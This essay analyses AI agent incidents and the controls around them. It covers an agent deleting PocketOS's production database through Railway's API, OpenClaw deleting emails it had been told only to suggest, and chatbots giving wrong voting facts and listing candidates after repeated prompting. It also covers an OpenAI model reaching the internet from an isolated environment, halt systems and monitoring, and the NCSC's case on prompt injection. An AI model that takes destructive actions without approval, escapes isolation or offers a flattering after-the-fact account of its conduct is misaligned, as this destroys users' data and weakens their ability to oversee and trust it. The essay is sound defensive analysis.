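PocketOS had rules against this, but only in the prompt. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the systems an agent calls.

Turning the same rule into a check might not have prevented the deletion. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion was a web request to Railway, so a gate that enforced the rule word for word would have let it through. A schema check would also have passed the request, because it was well formed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company's programming interface, or API, treated the request like one from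 an ordinary script with a valid key.

A delay would have helped, but Railway applied one only to volumes deleted through its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Requests through the API took effect at once. The agent used the API, so the safeguard did not cover its request, which is a failure of complete mediation. The gap affected at least one other customer, who asked in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, for any copy of a volume from before the evening of April 13. An employee replied that the delay applies only to the website.

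Railway has since extended its deletion delay to the API, so the company can reverse a deletion after allowing it, which Ray's gates cannot do. Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata can hold actions back only if they can convincingly fake those actions. Railway's delay has a similar problem, because a delayed deletion can look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user called meirelon saw deleted volumes still on the list, thought the command had failed and kept repeating it, and an agent could make the same mistake.

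A narrower access key might also have prevented the loss, but PocketOS and Railway disagree about this and other points.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Every key has full rights | Narrower keys existed, but this one had the broadest rights |
| The backups | The deletion removed them, and the newest usable copy was three months old | They only appeared to be unavailable, and separate disaster backups existed |
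| The outcome | Three months of reservations lost | All data recovered |

The two accounts of the key are partly compatible. Railway offers keys for a whole account, a workspace or a project, and can restrict a project key to one environment. Crane wanted keys restricted by operation, such as a key that could change a web domain but not delete a volume. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps. A project key for managing the live system's domains might therefore also have been able to delete its data.

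The accounts of the outcome differ partly because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data. Railway later confirmed the recovery to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). The OECD's AI-generated entry on the case in a public incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". Anyone who used such entries to total permanent losses would probably overstate this one.

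Crane also presents a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. The agent generated this text after Crane asked why it had deleted the data, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Live Science notes that agents can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence of what it did, though it might not explain why.

### A mailbox and a lost instruction

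In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until Yue approved. The agent deleted hundreds of emails. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to end its processes.

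Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shorter version left out the instruction to wait. Yue was not sure this was the whole explanation. Before the incident, Yue had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but may have missed some.

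OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring Yue's commands, but if Yue is right about compaction, the original command was no longer in the model's input. A gate on the email tool could have recorded that approval was missing outside the model's text, where compaction could not remove it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been even simpler, with little loss of usefulness, because the agent only had to make suggestions.

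The attempts to stop the agent seem to have depended on the model too. A gate with Ray's revocation rule would have blocked every further action without involving the model. Ending the processes worked because it didn't involve the model either. The agent later apologized and wrote that it had saved the approval requirement in its memory as a hard rule, but that rule is another instruction that the model has to follow.

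OpenClaw had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this was not evidence that it could handle a larger one like the real inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford discussed the case at a technology conference and called for audits of an agent's whole chain of actions, to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. Crawford also said the agent had deleted the "entire inbox", which is more than the other accounts report.

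### Chatbots on voting

Before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A consultancy had tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained more serious errors that could have led someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

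Anthropic replied that part of the test used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the safeguards on its own website, Claude.ai, include a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality and a banner that directs people with questions about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Developers who use the model through the API have to provide their own equivalents, so, as with Railway's delay, a safeguard on the website may be missing from the API.

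But the nonprofit had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar. If that is right, inactive safeguards explain little of the error rate. This is plausible, because neither the prompt nor the banner checks an answer, and the banner only puts a better source beside it.

Web search can supply current information, but the model may not search. In Anthropic's tests in April, Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of questions about the midterms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. A model can also search and still report the wrong date. In one example from the study, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Ordinary code could have prevented this by copying the deadlines from an official record, if the record was current and the code looked up the right district.

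Anthropic had also tested Claude on 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. A response counted as appropriate if it helped with a legitimate request or declined a harmful one. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The test scored only whether Claude helped or declined, so these results do not measure whether a deadline in a response is correct.

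NPR tested five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. Anthropic said Claude produced its lists in response to criteria in the prompts. Abdiaziz Ahmed, of the Brennan Center, told NPR that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time." Training cannot guarantee this. A filter could block every reply that names a candidate, but it would also block the answer to a voter who asks who is on the ballot.

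### Training without the internet

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), attributes this to a configuration error. The rule against internet access was simple, but the network did not implement it correctly. A proof that assumed an isolated network would still have been valid, but it would not have applied to this network.

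OpenAI's monitoring detected the breach, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Later that month it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's wider approach, which combines isolation with training, monitoring and safeguards that block actions.

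According to 凤凰网, the new arrangements use sandboxes to restrict the files, tools and network addresses a model can use, and separate controls to cut the training computers off from the internet. An error in one layer should therefore matter less, unless the same error affects several. OpenAI concedes that it cannot guarantee the isolation, and has its strongest models continually test it. Anderson's point about tiger teams applies to these tests too, since a failed attempt to break out does not show that no way out exists.

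OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The software that runs the models enforces the order, so the stop does not depend on each research team or on how the model responds. The system fails closed, so frontier research jobs stop if it breaks. Yue had no such control from the phone. But a halt limits damage that has already begun. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a stop that took the full 35 would have come too late.

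EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitoring now covers all internal uses of the models that involve tools. The descriptions of all these controls come from OpenAI, which does not present them as proof of safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

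### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evaluations for this. One deletion disproves a claim of impossibility, but it is almost no evidence of how often agents delete databases. To estimate that rate, someone would have to count the sessions in which an agent had the necessary rights and deleted nothing.

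Crane lists several earlier cases in which Cursor's agent destroyed data or ignored instructions, and calls them a pattern. The cases show that the problem was not unique to PocketOS. They don't show how common it is, because a tool with enough users will accumulate such cases even if failures are rare, and people seldom publicize a deletion that a gate blocked. Yue's post had close to ten million views, partly because of Yue's job, and the same failure in an unknown person's mailbox might have gone unreported.

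The voting study differs in that it counted correct answers as well as errors, but its rates apply only to the questions the researchers asked. For actual use, Anthropic reported that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Even that small share would mean 10,000 requests in every hundred million conversations.

The people who explain the causes also have a stake in the explanation. Crane had contacted lawyers when writing about Railway, and Abdelwahab was defending Railway's product while promoting its tools for agents. The evidence is strong where they agree, as on the API's lack of a delay. Yue had less reason to shift the blame and called the episode a "rookie mistake", but could only infer what the agent's software had done.

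### Asking a person first

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would not be enough if the agent can supply it, nor would an email if the agent manages the mailbox, as OpenClaw did for Yue. The approval has to arrive through a channel that the agent cannot use, such as the separate confirmation screen in LeanGuard's design.

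Even then, the gate guarantees only that someone approved, and its error rate depends on how carefully that person reads. The approval rate is a poor measure of this care. Suppose an airline's agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99%, and one who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100%. To distinguish the two, the airline would have to add test requests that look harmful but have no real effect, and count how many the reviewer approves.

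### The NCSC's case for limiting what models can do

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues for treating language models as components that attackers can always mislead.

In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command in a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A language model has no such separation. The airline's instructions and a passenger's email both reach it as tokens, and it computes the next token from all of them. Training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking the email as data, can reduce the risk but does not create a firm boundary.

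David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special rights for someone who lacks them. The NCSC advises operators to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and to limit the possible damage with deterministic safeguards on actions. It also advises them to log tool calls, because failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

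Even if the argument holds, a model might learn to ignore planted instructions almost every time, and only tests could show how often it fails. But an operator who needs a guarantee has to get it from something other than the model's training. CaMeL, which the NCSC cites, provides one by keeping the email away from the model that writes the plan.

The NCSC also repeats a rule from a social media discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the airline's assistant could do only what a passenger may do after reading that passenger's email. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

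Neither PocketOS nor Yue reported a planted instruction, but limits on tools work regardless of why a model proposes a bad action. The rule about dropping rights is less general. It would have protected Yue's mailbox, because people who send an email have no right to delete other emails from the recipient's inbox, but it would not have protected PocketOS, whose agent was working with the company's own files.

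David C warns against relying on filters for known malicious phrases, because attackers can rephrase a message in endless ways. The later proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev supports this warning, although it is a research result, not official guidance.

### What vendors claim

The NCSC advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their products reduce it. Claims about preventing accidents need similar care. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would damage live systems. Crane does not report whether PocketOS had turned them on, so it is unclear whether the guardrails failed in the incident or never ran.

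Railway's Guardrails feature had only two policies at the time, both about exposing services to the public internet, and neither restricted deletion. The 48-hour delay was the more relevant fix, although Abdelwahab promises in the post's title that guardrails fix the problem.

Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's special connection for agents has a predefined set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." The fixed set does guarantee that an agent cannot use other tools through the connection. But the agent can still misuse a tool in the set, and an agent with another key can bypass the connection, as PocketOS's agent did when it sent its request straight to the API.

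*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) separates the actions a model proposes from those the host application authorizes, using permission settings, confirmations and a record that people can replay. Jin, Jiao and Tong claim only that this makes an agent's actions easier to govern and inspect. They write that Agentao provides no formal safety guarantees and that operators still need secure tools and careful policies.
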